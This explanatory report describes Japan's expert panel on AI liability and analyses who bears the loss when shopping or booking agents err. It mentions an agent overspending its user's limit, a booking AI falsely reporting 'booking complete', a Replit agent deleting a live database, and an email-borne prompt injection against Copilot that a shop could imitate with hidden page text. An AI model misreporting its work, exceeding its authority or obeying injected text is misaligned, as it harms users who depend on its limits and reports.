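# Japan's government panel on AI liability: the cases it must decide and the law it starts from

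## The panel, its task and the law it starts from

On 24 November 2026, a Japanese government panel of 12 experts met for the first time at the Digital Agency. It must work out who is liable when an AI system causes loss, and how to compensate the people who suffer it. The government wants answers before AI agents become common. These systems carry out tasks of several steps for a user, such as choosing, ordering and paying for a product. An agent might make a purchase its user did not intend, or fail to cancel a hotel reservation (Jiji Press, 2026, *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*). Present law does not make clear whether the user, the provider who offers the agent as a service, or the developer who built it would be liable for the loss.

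The panel considers civil liability, a duty under private law to perform a contract or pay compensation. Fines and criminal punishment are separate, and other committees mostly handle them.

Joji Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the group, whose full name is the expert panel on AI and digital reform. The other members include legal scholars, practising lawyers and heads of AI companies. *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か 政府の専門調査会が初会合、資格業務の線引きも論点* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a news site's review of the papers for the first meeting, lists sections of the Ministry of Justice, the Consumer Affairs Agency and the economy ministry among the observers. The Ministry of Justice is responsible for the Civil Code and the Consumer Affairs Agency for the Product Liability Act, so the officials who would have to draft any change to either law can follow the discussion from the start.

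Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister (a deputy minister) for digital transformation, told the members he hoped for "a social framework that does not create a vacuum of responsibility". The term "vacuum of responsibility" also appears in the panel's papers, where it means harm for which nobody is liable.

### How the panel came about

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi started the work on 1 October 2026 with an instruction to ministers at a meeting of the Japan Growth Strategy Council. On 20 October the cabinet created the AI and digital reform promotion council, which includes ministers and ten outside experts and replaces a digital reform council dating from 2023. The new council first met on 22 October, for half an hour. The prime minister's office (首相官邸) published an account of the meeting, *ＡＩ・デジタル改革推進会議* (2026). Ministers reported on their progress with Takaichi's instruction, and Minoru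 Kihara, the chief cabinet secretary and one of the council's two chairs, asked for an interim report by the end of the year.

The other chair, Toshiharu Furukawa, is the minister for AI and digital reform. He brought a paper listing the issues for the council, which *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合 改革原則や実装計画、年末に中間整理* (春夏冬, 2026) describes in detail. Furukawa's paper included a proposal that the government clarify how existing law applies to contracts that people make through AI agents, working from cases in which an agent goes beyond what its user intended. Nobody at that stage was asking for a new statute on AI liability.

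Emiko Maruyama, a Keio University professor who specialises in civil and consumer law, called legal uncertainty about AI agents and robots an urgent problem, according to a summary of the official minutes in *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Lawmakers wrote the existing rules for humans, so lawyers cannot always say whether an AI agent's act has the same legal effect as a person's, or who bears the consequences.

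As a partial remedy, Maruyama proposed that providers design their agents to stop and ask the user before they conclude a contract or make a payment. The user then makes the decision, and contract law can treat it much as it treats a click on an online shop's order button. Maruyama accepted that this design does not suit transactions that depend on speed. Those would need contract terms that an agent can assess, an environment in which nobody deceives it, and a second AI able to restrain an agent that runs out of control. Even then, somebody has to bear the risk of unexpected behaviour. Maruyama asked for rules on how to divide that risk, and for reliable records of what agents do.

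Figures in Furukawa's paper bear on how long the confirmation step will stay practical. They are for the longest task that AI can complete with an 80% success rate, which means one in five still fails. Measured by the time a human expert would need, that task took about one second in 2019, about one minute in 2023 and about three hours in 2026, doubling roughly every seven months. Work that would take an expert three hours involves many small choices, and a user who must approve each of them might as well do the job alone. A single approval at the end takes less effort, but it can't prevent harm that happens earlier in the task.

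At the same meeting, Furukawa announced that an expert panel under the council would study these questions, and on 10 November the council's chairs formally decided to convene it. Five of the panel's 12 members, including Shishido and Maruyama, also sit on the council. The council handles government-wide policy, while the panel examines the legal interpretation and the technology.

The panel has two subjects. The first is how much of the work that the law reserves for qualified people, such as lawyers and tax accountants, an AI service may do. The second is liability for acts done through AI. Both are difficult because the people who wrote the existing rules assumed that a human would be acting.

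### The liability agenda

The panel's secretariat centred the liability work on four topics, listed roughly in the order they would come up in a dispute.

- Formation and effect of contracts: whether there is a contract at all, and whom it binds. The secretariat's own example is a shopping agent that spends 50,000 yen after its user set a limit of 20,000.
- Contractual liability: who must make good a contract that somebody has failed to perform or has performed badly.
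- Relief for victims: how an injured person obtains compensation, including someone who never chose to deal with an AI and has no contract with anyone involved.
- Identity checks and logs: how to establish afterwards which agent acted, on whose authority, and what it did.

The panel will also look at dealings between AIs, where a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's and no human on either side reads the terms. It will consider whether victims could use product liability law, which does not require them to prove that anyone was careless. The last two topics are insurance and accident investigation. An insurer can pay an injured person early and argue about fault with the other companies later, and investigators can look for the cause of an accident without having to decide who should pay for it.

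According to 日本時事新聞, outsiders can rarely see how an AI system reached a decision, which makes it hard for a victim to prove that the system caused the harm. The secretariat made the panel's agenda so broad for this reason. A rule that makes the developer liable for faulty software does little for a victim who cannot show that the software was faulty. Logs and accident investigation therefore belong on the agenda along with the question of who should be responsible, and they may turn out to matter more.

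The secretariat also wrote that AI agents can produce situations unlike those that existing law typically assumes, and that ministries should discuss them together without waiting for particular services to reach the market. Waiting has an advantage, because courts develop liability law from real disputes, with evidence and two parties who each have a reason to test the other's account, so the resulting rules fit at least some real facts. The panel has to work largely from invented cases, but it can act sooner. Companies would then know what liability they faced before they launched a service, and the first people to lose money would not have to finance the lawsuits that settle the law for everyone else.

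The Consumer Commission, a government body that advises on consumer policy, has its own expert panel on AI, which examines some of the same issues from the consumer's point of view.

### The timetable and the interim report

The secretariat planned the panel's second meeting for 3 December. It gave the panel until the council's December meeting to settle a basic position on reserved professional work and finish a set of general principles for AI and digital reform. The panel has more time for its work on liability, which continues into 2027, and aims to report on it as early as June.

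The June date comes from the government's planning calendar. The panel's conclusions are meant to feed into three documents due around then: the next basic plan for AI, the 2027 plan for digital policy and the annual plan for regulatory reform. None of these is a law. If the panel recommends only an interpretation of the existing rules, the government can publish it as guidance. Companies will probably follow that guidance, but it does not bind judges. If the panel recommends different rules, ministries must draft a bill and the Diet, Japan's parliament, must pass it, so victims would not benefit until well after June 2027.

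The council met again on 7 December and compiled its interim report. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan Govt to Draw Up AI, Digital Reform Principles*, reported that the government will draw up principles to guide every ministry and agency, and that the council believes humans should make final decisions and bear final responsibility. In November, the panel's secretariat had worked from the same premise about responsibility.

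This rule excludes making the AI itself pay compensation. That was hardly possible anyway, because under present law an AI system cannot hold rights or owe duties, and it has no money of its own. The rule does not help the panel choose between the user, the provider and the developer, which is most of what it has to decide.

The other half of the rule, on final decisions, could be harder to apply. A strict reading would require something like Maruyama's confirmation step every time an agent concludes a contract. But the draft principles before the panel in November also said that people should generally use a technology once it is confirmed to be at least as accurate and safe as a human. An agent that has authority to pay and does so unasked fits that principle better than it fits the rule on final decisions. One way to reconcile the two is to treat the user's original instruction, with its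 budget and limits, as the final human decision. This works as long as the agent follows the instruction, but in the hard cases it doesn't.

The government also wants AI to do more work. It will review more than 16,000 regulations and ordinances to see whether AI could take over tasks that now require a person to be present or to inspect something visually. It plans to present a policy for this review by March 2027, three months before the liability report is due. More inspections by AI will mean more disputes about inspections that went wrong, and these will have to be decided under the existing liability rules, at least for a time.

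### The AI Act and its planned amendment

Japan's AI Act, which the Diet passed in May 2025, gives someone who has lost money through an AI system no grounds to sue. The Act is a framework for promoting and steering the technology. According to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law-firm newsletter, only Article 7 of its 28 articles in substance addresses businesses. Under that article, they are to make active use of AI and cooperate with government policy. No article carries a penalty. Under Article 16, the state studies cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and gives guidance and advice based on its findings. The government now wants stronger powers. An early draft of 11 November, described in 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), had four parts: a duty on companies with AI above a certain level of performance to take safety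 measures against specified risks, reports from those companies to the state, official recommendations, and orders with penalties for disobedience. A week later, the working group behind the draft, which Shishido also chairs, limited the penalties to companies that fail to report or to obey an order, and included foreign companies, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). On 27 November, the government's AI strategy panel outlined the resulting bill. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) highlighted a duty on providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Companies would owe all these duties, and pay any fines, to the state. A victim might be able to cite a breach as a sign of carelessness in an ordinary lawsuit, but the bill is aimed at attacks with computers or with chemical and nuclear weapons, which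 are very different from a purchase of unwanted earphones.

### Three routes to compensation

Victims therefore depend on general private law, most of it in the Civil Code of 1896 and the Product Liability Act of 1994. These two laws offer three main routes to compensation, and a victim may be able to try more than one.

The first is contract. A claimant must prove that the other side owed them something under a contract, that it failed to perform this properly, and that the failure caused the loss. The other side is not liable if it can show that it was not responsible for the cause of the failure. This is often the easiest route, because the claimant can point to a promise, but it can be used only against whoever made that promise. A user normally has a contract with the provider of an AI service but not with the developer of the model built into it, and a passer-by has no contract with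 either.

Tort law covers wrongs between people whether or not they have a contract with each other. The claimant must prove that the defendant intentionally or negligently infringed a right or a legally protected interest, and that this caused the loss. The usual ground is negligence, the failure to take the care the law expects. An AI system cannot be negligent, so the fault has to lie with a person or a company. If the developer tested the system sensibly and the user supervised it sensibly, but it still did something nobody foresaw, there may be no negligence to find. This is the clearest way a vacuum of responsibility can arise without anyone behaving badly.

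Product liability removes that obstacle because it does not depend on whether the manufacturer was careless. The claimant must prove that a product had a defect, meaning that it lacked the safety it should ordinarily have had, and that the defect caused injury to a person or damage to property other than the product itself. However, the Act limits "product" to movable goods that somebody has manufactured or processed. That includes a robot but, on the usual reading, not a program that runs on a distant server.

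In August 2025 the economy ministry opened a study group on civil liability for AI use. Its officials explained why in a briefing paper, 経済産業省's *第１回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 事務局説明資料* (2025). They wrote that it was unclear how tort and product liability law applied to AI, and that this uncertainty discouraged companies from using or developing it. They also feared that trials would drag on because judges would need specialist technical knowledge to decide them. The study group's work led in April 2026 to guidance on how existing law applies, 経済産業省's *ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き* (2026).

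The hotel booking from the panel's first day shows how the routes work. Suppose a user tells an agent to cancel a room, the agent fails to do it, and the hotel charges for the night. The hotel has done nothing wrong and holds a valid booking, so the user has to pay if the hotel's terms allow the charge. The user can then try to recover the money from the agent's provider under their contract. The user has a good claim if the provider undertook to carry out cancellations, but if the terms of service describe the agent as a tool that assists with travel planning, the provider will argue that it made no such promise.

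The user's only claim against the developer is in tort, which requires showing what a careful developer would have done differently. The evidence is probably in logs that the provider or the developer keeps and the user has never seen. Product liability does not apply, because there is no physical product and nobody has been injured or had their belongings damaged. The user may well end up paying for an empty room, and because the sum is too small to justify a lawsuit, a court is unlikely ever to decide whether the user should have had to pay.

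Everyone in this example agrees that the user booked the room. When an agent buys something its user never asked for, the parties can dispute even whether the user made the purchase, and the seller wants to be paid.

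## A shopping agent that spends 50,000 yen instead of 20,000

The panel's example has four parties. Company A developed an ordering function, and company B offers a shopping agent. C, a consumer, asks the agent to buy one pair of earphones for at most 20,000 yen and authorizes it to pay. The agent orders a pair for 50,000 yen, and shop D accepts the order.

According to 日本時事新聞, the secretariat's paper gives examples of duties for A, B and C. A should develop and design its function properly, and B should design its service well and explain it properly. C should look after the login and the powers given to the agent, and should check individual transactions. How far these duties go depends on the contracts and the circumstances. The secretariat did not say who pays for the earphones, and it listed no duties for D.

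C's duty to check transactions is hard to reconcile with the agent's power to pay. If C only has to read the order confirmation, the check comes too late to prevent the order.

C's complaint may still come early enough to undo the purchase. Under the economy ministry's rules on how existing law applies to online trade, *電子商取引及び情報財取引等に関する準則* (経済産業省, 2025), an automatic message that an order has arrived does not count as acceptance if it states that the shop will confirm separately. Some shops' terms put acceptance as late as dispatch, so if C complains within hours, there may be no contract yet and D may be willing to drop the order. Even after delivery, the law on mail-order sales gives buyers eight days to return goods at their own expense, unless the shop has advertised different terms. The panel's example becomes a real dispute when D has excluded returns or C notices too late.

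D's claim against C for the price is separate from C's claim against B or A for the loss. Between C and D, the extra 30,000 yen is not treated separately, because no rule turns the order into a sale for 20,000 yen. Either the sale binds C, who owes 50,000 yen, or it doesn't, and C returns the earphones and D refunds the whole price.

C's loss may also be less than 30,000 yen, because C now owns more expensive earphones than the pair requested. If C resells them for 35,000 yen and then buys a pair for 20,000, C has spent 35,000 yen in all instead of 20,000, so the loss is 15,000 yen.

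### The agent as a tool

The simplest theory treats the agent as C's tool and the order as C's own declaration. German scholars have argued about this for more than twenty years, and Japanese scholars have borrowed from them. Yutaka Usui noted in *「コンピュータ・AIによる契約締結」に関わる法律行為法上の論点整理と解決手法の覚書* (2021) that there was still little literature on contracts made by AI, in contrast to liability for driverless cars. Takashi Nakaya, a law professor at Ritsumeikan University, set out the main German positions in *AIを利用した意思表示と錯誤取消に関する一考察* (2025).

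The tool theory starts from the example of a vending machine. Its owner doesn't know who will buy a drink or when, but has decided in advance to sell one to anyone who inserts the right coins. The machine needs no will of its own, because the owner's earlier decision covers every sale.

A shopping agent has more freedom than a vending machine because it chooses the product, the shop and the price. Cornelius, a German scholar writing in 2002, argued that each order still results from the user's decision, since a user who sets limits knows that every order will normally fall within them. Cornelius added that the other party may reasonably trust the user to honour the agent's agreements.

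In the earphone case, things did not go normally, and nothing C decided leads to a price of 50,000 yen. The only reason left to hold C to the order is that the shop, D, trusted it. That reason is reasonable, because D received what looked like an ordinary order and could not have known about the limit. But holding C liable to protect D is hard to reconcile with the idea that the order expresses what C wanted.

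Under the tool theory, the sale stands, C owes D 50,000 yen, and C has to recover the loss from B. C can avoid this only by showing that the order was a mistake.

### Rescinding the order for mistake

Article 95 of the Civil Code allows people to rescind a declaration they made by mistake if the mistake is important given the transaction's purpose and ordinary commercial understanding. It covers two kinds of mistake. In the first, the declaration doesn't match what the person intended, as when someone means to type 1 and types 11. In the second, the person declares what they intend but is wrong about a circumstance on which they based the declaration. They can then rescind only if they had indicated that the circumstance was the basis for the transaction.

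Lawyers could put the earphone purchase in either category. They could argue that C's intention and declaration do not match, because C intended to spend up to 20,000 yen and the order was for 50,000. They could also argue that C intended to buy whatever the agent chose, and was wrong only in believing that it would respect the limit. In that case, C would have to show that the limit was indicated, presumably to D, as the basis of the purchase. C told the agent about the limit, but nothing in the panel's example suggests that the shop was told.

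Which of these readings applies may depend on the technical cause of the error. Nakaya cites a 2005 German Federal Court of Justice decision about a price that was correctly entered as 2,650 euros but that faulty software changed to 245 euros before it reached the other party. The court treated this as a mistake in the declaration itself. If a program had miscalculated the price before anyone entered it, the mistake would have concerned only the reasons for the declaration, and German law usually does not allow people to rescind a declaration for that kind of mistake.

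If A's ordering function lost C's limit or misread a digit, C's case resembles the one with the altered price. If the agent compared several pairs and ranked sound quality above the budget, the error happened earlier, while the agent was still choosing. C receives the same parcel either way and would need the agent's logs to find out which happened.

Under Article 95, C also cannot rescind if C's own gross negligence caused the mistake, unless the other party made the same mistake, knew about it, or failed to notice it through gross negligence. It seems harsh to call C grossly negligent for trusting a service that accepted a spending limit. The answer might differ if the agent had overspent twice before and C had kept using it.

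Consumers who buy online have extra protection. Article 3 of the special law on consumers' electronic contracts sets aside the gross negligence rule, so even a very careless consumer can rescind an order they did not intend. The law was written for input mistakes. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (経済産業省) gives two examples: ordering 11 items instead of one, and pressing an order button thinking it cancels. The protection covers only a mismatch between what the consumer intended and what they declared. It does not apply if the business asked the consumer to confirm the order or the consumer told the business that no confirmation was necessary.

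It is doubtful whether C can use this protection. The ministry describes it as covering consumers who order by following steps that the business displays on a screen. An agent that sends its order straight to D's server uses no screen. An agent that operates a web browser does go through D's pages, including the final one that asks whether the order is correct, but C never sees them. The ministry's test is whether the shop has, in substance, asked the consumer to confirm. D will argue that it did so by showing its usual confirmation page, where the button was clicked, and C will argue that the page put the question only to the agent.

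D might also argue that C gave up the right to a confirmation page by giving the agent the power to pay. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry's position on one-click ordering makes this argument difficult. During a public consultation on the rules, a respondent asked the ministry to state that consumers waive confirmation when they choose a one-click button displayed next to an ordinary one. The ministry declined, replying that consumers must actively, and by their own judgement, make clear to the business that they do not need the confirmation step, and that whether they have done so depends on the case. Since even a button on the shop's own page may not be enough, a setting in B's app that D has never seen is a weak basis for a waiver.

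If C rescinds, D refunds the 50,000 yen and takes the earphones back. C no longer loses the extra 30,000 yen, but D has paid for postage and card processing and may have to sell an opened box at a discount. German law requires a person who rescinds for mistake to compensate the other side for losses from relying on the declaration. Article 95 has no such rule, so D would have to sue C or B in tort and prove negligence, which few sellers would do over such a small loss.

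### What the rules on AI speakers add

The economy ministry has considered a similar problem with AI speakers, voice-controlled devices that can place orders. Its working group discussed a draft rule on them in April 2018, according to 経済産業省's *IT利活用ビジネスに関するルール整備ワーキンググループ（第10回）議事要旨* (2018). The current e-commerce rules cover two situations, one in which the speaker registers an order nobody gave and one in which the buyer misspeaks when ordering.

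The distinction is useful because a contract requires an offer. Someone whose conversation the speaker misheard has not made one, so the natural argument is that there is no contract to rescind. A buyer who names the wrong product has made an offer and must rely on the law of mistake, which has an exception for gross negligence.

The earphones case falls between the two situations. C did ask for earphones, unlike the person whose speaker misheard a conversation, and did so correctly, unlike the person who misspoke. The error arose later, in the software. The ministry also limited its chapter to cases where one company supplies both the speaker and the AI service behind it, while the panel has deliberately separated A, B and D. The panel can borrow the ministry's method of asking at which step the order went wrong, but it will need its own answer for a software error that follows a correct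 instruction.

### The agent as an agent in law

If C had sent a friend to the shop, the Civil Code would have a complete set of rules. Under Article 99, if an agent acts within their authority and indicates that they act for the principal, their declaration takes effect directly for the principal. Under Article 110, which covers one form of apparent authority, the principal is still liable when the agent exceeds their authority if the other side had reasonable grounds to believe the agent was authorized.

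Suppose the friend has C's permission to spend 20,000 yen and spends 50,000. If D had good reason to trust the friend, the sale stands and C must pay. C can then claim the loss from the friend, who owed C the care of a good manager under the rules on mandate, the contract by which one person handles business for another. If D had no good reason, C owes nothing unless C approves the purchase afterwards. D can instead hold the friend to the contract or claim damages under Article 117, which covers people who act as agents without authority.

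This arrangement stops working when a program takes the friend's place. JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation that works on data protection and digital trust, explained in *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理* (2026) that an AI agent is not a legal subject, so the rules on agency and mandate do not apply to it directly. If a court applied Article 110 by analogy and found that D had no good reason to trust the agent, the contract would not bind C. D's claim under Article 117 would then be against the software, which has no money. Cornelius made the same objection to agency rules in German law.

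A court could avoid the problem by treating company B as C's agent and the software as B's tool. B can hold rights, owe duties and pay damages, so Articles 99, 110 and 117 could all apply to it. The court would have to find that C authorised B to buy on C's behalf. B's terms of service will probably describe the arrangement as the supply of software, and the panel could usefully say when a court should look past that description.

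It is also unclear what D could reasonably have believed. If C's agent logs in with C's password and pays with C's card, D sees an order from C and has no reason to think about anyone's authority. Article 110 can still apply by analogy. The Supreme Court applied it this way in 1969, when an agent exceeded their powers while acting in the principal's own name and the other side reasonably believed it was dealing with the principal. The e-commerce rules also start from apparent authority when someone shops with another person's ID or card details. On this approach, D has a fairly strong case because 50,000 yen is an ordinary price for good earphones.

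If the order is labelled as sent by an AI, D knows that the AI was acting on an instruction but not what the instruction was. Shops know roughly what a company's purchasing manager may normally buy, but no comparable custom exists for shopping agents, so a court would have little to go on except the order itself. One pair of earphones would raise no suspicion, but forty pairs sent to a private flat probably should.

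Perhaps nobody at D believed anything about the order, because D's own software accepted it in a fraction of a second. A court would then have to ask what D's staff would have thought had they seen the order, or what the people who set up the system expected.

### The blank form

A signed but partly blank form may be a closer comparison than the friend. In an example Nakaya takes from German textbooks, a borrower signs a loan application, leaves the amount blank and asks a helper to fill in 5,000 euros. The helper writes 7,000, and the bank approves the loan. The borrower cannot rescind, because anyone who hands over a signed blank accepts the risk of abuse and the bank could not see that anything was wrong.

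The German scholar Neuner would treat an AI that exceeds its user's limits in the same way. Because C let the agent fill in the product and the price, C would have to pay D even though the agent overspent, and could not plead mistake.

Dornis, another German scholar, reaches a similar result but thinks that even comparing the user to someone who signs a blank form goes too far. The signer has made an incomplete declaration, while the user of an autonomous system has only switched it on. Dornis therefore says the user has made no declaration, and bases liability on the trust the user created. D would lose this protection if it knew, or ought to have known, that the agent was malfunctioning. It makes no difference whether C could have foreseen the error.

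Dornis argues, in part, that users who must pay for their systems' errors have a reason to get better systems and cannot pass the cost to everyone else. This makes sense for the businesses Dornis had in mind, because a trading company can test its software, change supplier or pay for a better version. C has a phone app and could not have improved A's ordering function, so making C pay does little to improve shopping agents unless C can recover the money from B.

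A. Zimmermann, whose survey Nakaya follows for much of the debate, objects to both the tool theory and Dornis's theory because they leave almost no room for rescission. German law lets principals rescind when a human agent makes a mistake, and Zimmermann would apply that rule to AI by analogy. The court would then look for an error in how the software handled the order and ignore whether the result matched the user's expectations. C could rescind if the agent misread 50,000 yen as 15,000, but not if it read the price correctly and ordered anyway. Zimmermann makes two exceptions. If the instructions left the software no discretion, the user's own typing error would count as the mistake. If the AI was obviously inadequate, the user would have to keep to the contract.

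Zimmermann's solution would suit Japan less well than Germany. German law allows rescission even after gross negligence and compensates the other side for its wasted costs. Japan's Civil Code generally does neither, so a court that copied the right to rescind without the compensation would move more of the loss to shops than Zimmermann intended. It would also, oddly, leave C better off with an agent that cannot read prices than with one that ignores them.

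Under most of these theories, C must pay D, at least at first, if D had no sign of the limit. That seems right, because D sold its earphones at the advertised price to a buyer who was using software to shop, and D had no chance to prevent the error.

B did have that opportunity, because its service accepted an instruction with a number in it and could easily have compared the price with that number. C should therefore have a good claim against B for breach of contract if B promised to follow C's instructions. B can argue that its terms excluded liability, which raises questions about unfair terms. It can also argue that C received an order confirmation and ignored it for three weeks. A court can reduce compensation when the claimant's own carelessness added to the loss, and this is probably where the panel's duty to check individual transactions would matter in practice. C has no contract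 with A and would have to prove negligence to claim against it, but B can pursue A under their contract.

### The hotel booking that the agent does not cancel

*Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* paired the unwanted purchase with a hotel reservation that an agent fails to cancel. The theories above barely apply to the hotel case. If the agent sent nothing to the hotel, there is no declaration to attribute to the user or rescind for mistake, and no act that exceeded the agent's authority. The booking stands whether one regards the agent as a tool, as something like a human agent or as someone filling in a blank form.

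In a case of omission, the whole dispute is therefore about the user's contract with the provider. The user has to prove that the provider promised to cancel and that a cancellation in time would have saved the money. The amount of the loss is usually less open to dispute, because an unused hotel room has no value the next morning, whereas C can resell the earphones.

Sometimes the agent sends a cancellation but the hotel never reads it. Under the e-commerce rules, an emailed notice arrives when it is recorded in readable form in the mailbox that the recipient has designated or normally uses. If the hotel's system loses the message after that, the notice has still arrived, and the cancellation should take effect under the same principle. If the hotel's mail server was broken and recorded nothing, the notice normally counts as not having arrived, and the booking stands. The two failures can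 look the same to the user, and a log showing only that the agent sent the message is not enough to determine whether the user or the hotel bears the cost.

A false report of success makes things worse. Fumiko Kudo of Osaka University gave an example to the Consumer Commission in *デジタル・AIと消費者問題* (2025). A service uses a talking AI to phone restaurants and book tables. Customers have reported seeing "booking complete" in the app and then being turned away because the restaurant knew nothing about the booking. Kudo also noted that some apps listed restaurants without their consent and with incorrect information, and that sudden calls from a machine confused staff.

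No message reached the restaurant or the hotel, so the legal position did not change in either case. The diner has no table, and the hotel guest still has a room. But the app assured the diner that the table was booked. If a hotel agent reports that it could not cancel, the user can call the hotel, and a user who does nothing will have trouble blaming the provider for the whole charge. If the agent wrongly reports that it cancelled the booking, the user has no reason to check, and the provider has given false information about its own service. A claim based on that false information is considerably stronger than one based only on the agent's failure to act.

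The provider needs to have the agent get the hotel's acknowledgement of the cancellation and warn the user if none arrives before the deadline. Asking the user for permission beforehand would not help here, since the user already wants the cancellation.

### Asking the user before payment

For purchases, Maruyama's confirmation step would settle most of the difficulties above. If C sees "earphones, 50,000 yen" and approves, the order is C's own under any theory, and if C refuses, no order reaches D. Maruyama also expected the step to reassure users, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明* (2026).

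The screen has to be good enough to support that conclusion. The economy ministry's criteria for shops are a sensible model. Under them, the buyer should see the contents of the order, understand that pressing the button makes it final, and have a chance to correct it. A button far from the details may not be enough, even on the same page. By that standard, a phone notification that reads "Approve purchase?" without a price would be very weak evidence of what C wanted.

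Confirmation also affects who bears the loss if something still goes wrong. If C taps "approve" under a clearly displayed price of 50,000 yen, C will find it hard to blame B. Rescission may be harder too, since ignoring a plain price could count as gross negligence. The special protection for consumers might survive, because it depends on whether the shop, or someone acting for it, asked for confirmation, and B may be acting only for C. Even so, B has an interest in collecting approvals. If an agent asks for them forty times a week, users will tap without reading, and B will have a record of consent given with very little thought.

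Maruyama's exception for transactions that depend on speed applies, for example, to buying a cheap air ticket that could sell out while the buyer is asleep. An agent that waits until morning could miss the ticket, so the user needs a way to decide beforehand.

One of Maruyama's conditions, that nobody deceives the agent, also matters in the earphone case. Akihito Kobayashi, a technology writer, describes in *「AIが勝手にやった」は通用しない？* (2026) a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025. It let an attacker manipulate the assistant with a specially written email, without the recipient clicking anything. A shop could try something similar with hidden text on a product page. If D had steered the agent to the expensive pair this way, D could hardly claim reasonable grounds to trust the order.

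A reasonable compromise is for the agent to ask only when an order falls outside what the user has already approved. It could buy a pair for 18,000 yen without asking C, but would need C's approval for one at 50,000. This keeps most of the speed, but the agent has to detect when an order exceeds the limit, and in the panel's example it did not.

### Caps and proof of authority

A spending cap is more reliable if the agent cannot ignore it. Kobayashi makes this point with an incident from July 2025, when an AI agent from the programming service Replit deleted data from a customer's live database. A log can establish that the agent deleted the data, but does not prevent the deletion. Telling the agent not to delete anything is a weaker safeguard than never giving it the power to delete. C's "at most 20,000 yen" was only an instruction. If B had given the agent a payment credential that fails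 above 20,000 yen, the payment would have failed and D would not have shipped the earphones.

Kobayashi describes two mechanisms that companies are beginning to combine. The first gives the agent its own identity, like an employee card, instead of its user's password. The second gives it a limited power of attorney that other computers can read. In Kobayashi's example, an employee asks an agent to arrange a business trip. The agent may spend up to 50,000 yen on flights, use the company card only for this booking and change only calendar entries for the trip. Its authority expires two hours after the booking is complete, and anything outside these conditions needs human approval.

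The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard already distinguishes between the person whose authority is used and the program that uses it. The agent can do only what falls within the person's own authority, the general limit for that agent and the limit for the particular task. If C's card has a limit of 300,000 yen, B caps its agents at 100,000 yen and C's instruction permits 20,000 yen, the agent can spend up to 20,000 yen.

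Payment companies are building related systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* discusses Google's Agent Payment Protocol among the technical foundations for purchases through AI. *Agentic commerce*, by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, mentions platforms from Mastercard and Visa that use tokens, digital credentials that stand in for card details. It also points out that agents can commit users to terms the users have never seen, which a price cap does not prevent.

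The legal result would change if D could read proof of the agent's authority. Suppose the order reaches D with a credential that permits one pair of earphones for up to 20,000 yen, and D accepts 50,000 anyway. D no longer has reasonable grounds to believe the agent had authority, so it cannot rely on Article 110. C also has a stronger claim of mistake, because the limit now counts as something C indicated to D, and D was probably grossly negligent if it failed to notice the conflict. C gets the money back, and D bears the loss.

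The proof can also work against C. Suppose B's software writes 50,000 yen into the credential although C typed 20,000. D checks the credential, finds no problem and ships the earphones. D had very good reason to rely on it, so C will normally have to pay. But C can compare the instruction with the credential to show exactly where the error occurred, which makes the claim against B much easier to prove.

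Caps need careful wording, because a limit of 20,000 yen per order still allows an agent to place three orders for 18,000 yen each, and a limit on the first payment does not stop later subscription charges. Kobayashi's condition that the card works for only one booking would prevent both problems. There is also a commercial reason to hide the exact limit from D, since a shop that knows a buyer's maximum price has little reason to offer a lower one. The payment network could check the limit and tell D only whether the order falls within it.

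The panel could encourage all this without changing the Civil Code. It could issue guidance that a shop cannot rely on apparent authority if it accepts an order beyond a limit it was able to read, and that a provider that fails to enforce a numerical limit has broken its contract unless it can show why it was not responsible. Small shops would need time to install the necessary software, and until then most orders will arrive with no proof. For those orders, C should pay D and B should reimburse C. C will still bear the loss if B is insolvent or has excluded its liability, or if C decides that 15,000 yen is not worth pursuing, even though B could have prevented the loss by checking the price against the limit.

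## A trading program that paid 250 times the market price

When a shop's software accepts an order that no employee has seen, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the shop's. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), where programs acted for both sides and the buyers paid about 250 times the market price for cryptocurrency. Four of the five judges held that the contracts were binding, while the fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have undone them. The majority knew of no earlier case about algorithmic trading in which anyone had argued mistake.

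### How the price reached 10 bitcoin

Quoine ran an exchange where users traded cryptocurrencies with each other. It also traded there as a market maker, a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell so that other users have someone to trade with. Its chief technical officer estimated that Quoine did about 98% of the market-making on the exchange. One of its programs collected prices from other exchanges and used them to set Quoine's orders.

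On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords of several critical systems but forgot to update this program to match. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. No warning appeared because the relevant notification was off. Over the next six days, trading used up most of the remaining orders.

Two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software continually simulated a purchase at the prices then on offer to check whether they could repay it. With so few sell orders left, the simulation gave a distorted result. On 19 April, the software calculated that both customers were short of collateral and automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best available price, with no upper limit.

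The seller was B2C2, another market maker. Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had written almost all of its trading software. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen realised that it would stop working if it found too few orders, so he gave it a fallback price for selling ether. He first chose a very high number, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and finally to 10. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

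Around midnight, the automatic purchases filled the remaining lower-priced sell orders and then B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, though the ether was worth only a little over 12 bitcoin at the market rate. Pulsar's account held only about 13.5 bitcoin, too little to pay for the trades, but Quoine had not built in a check that buyers could pay.

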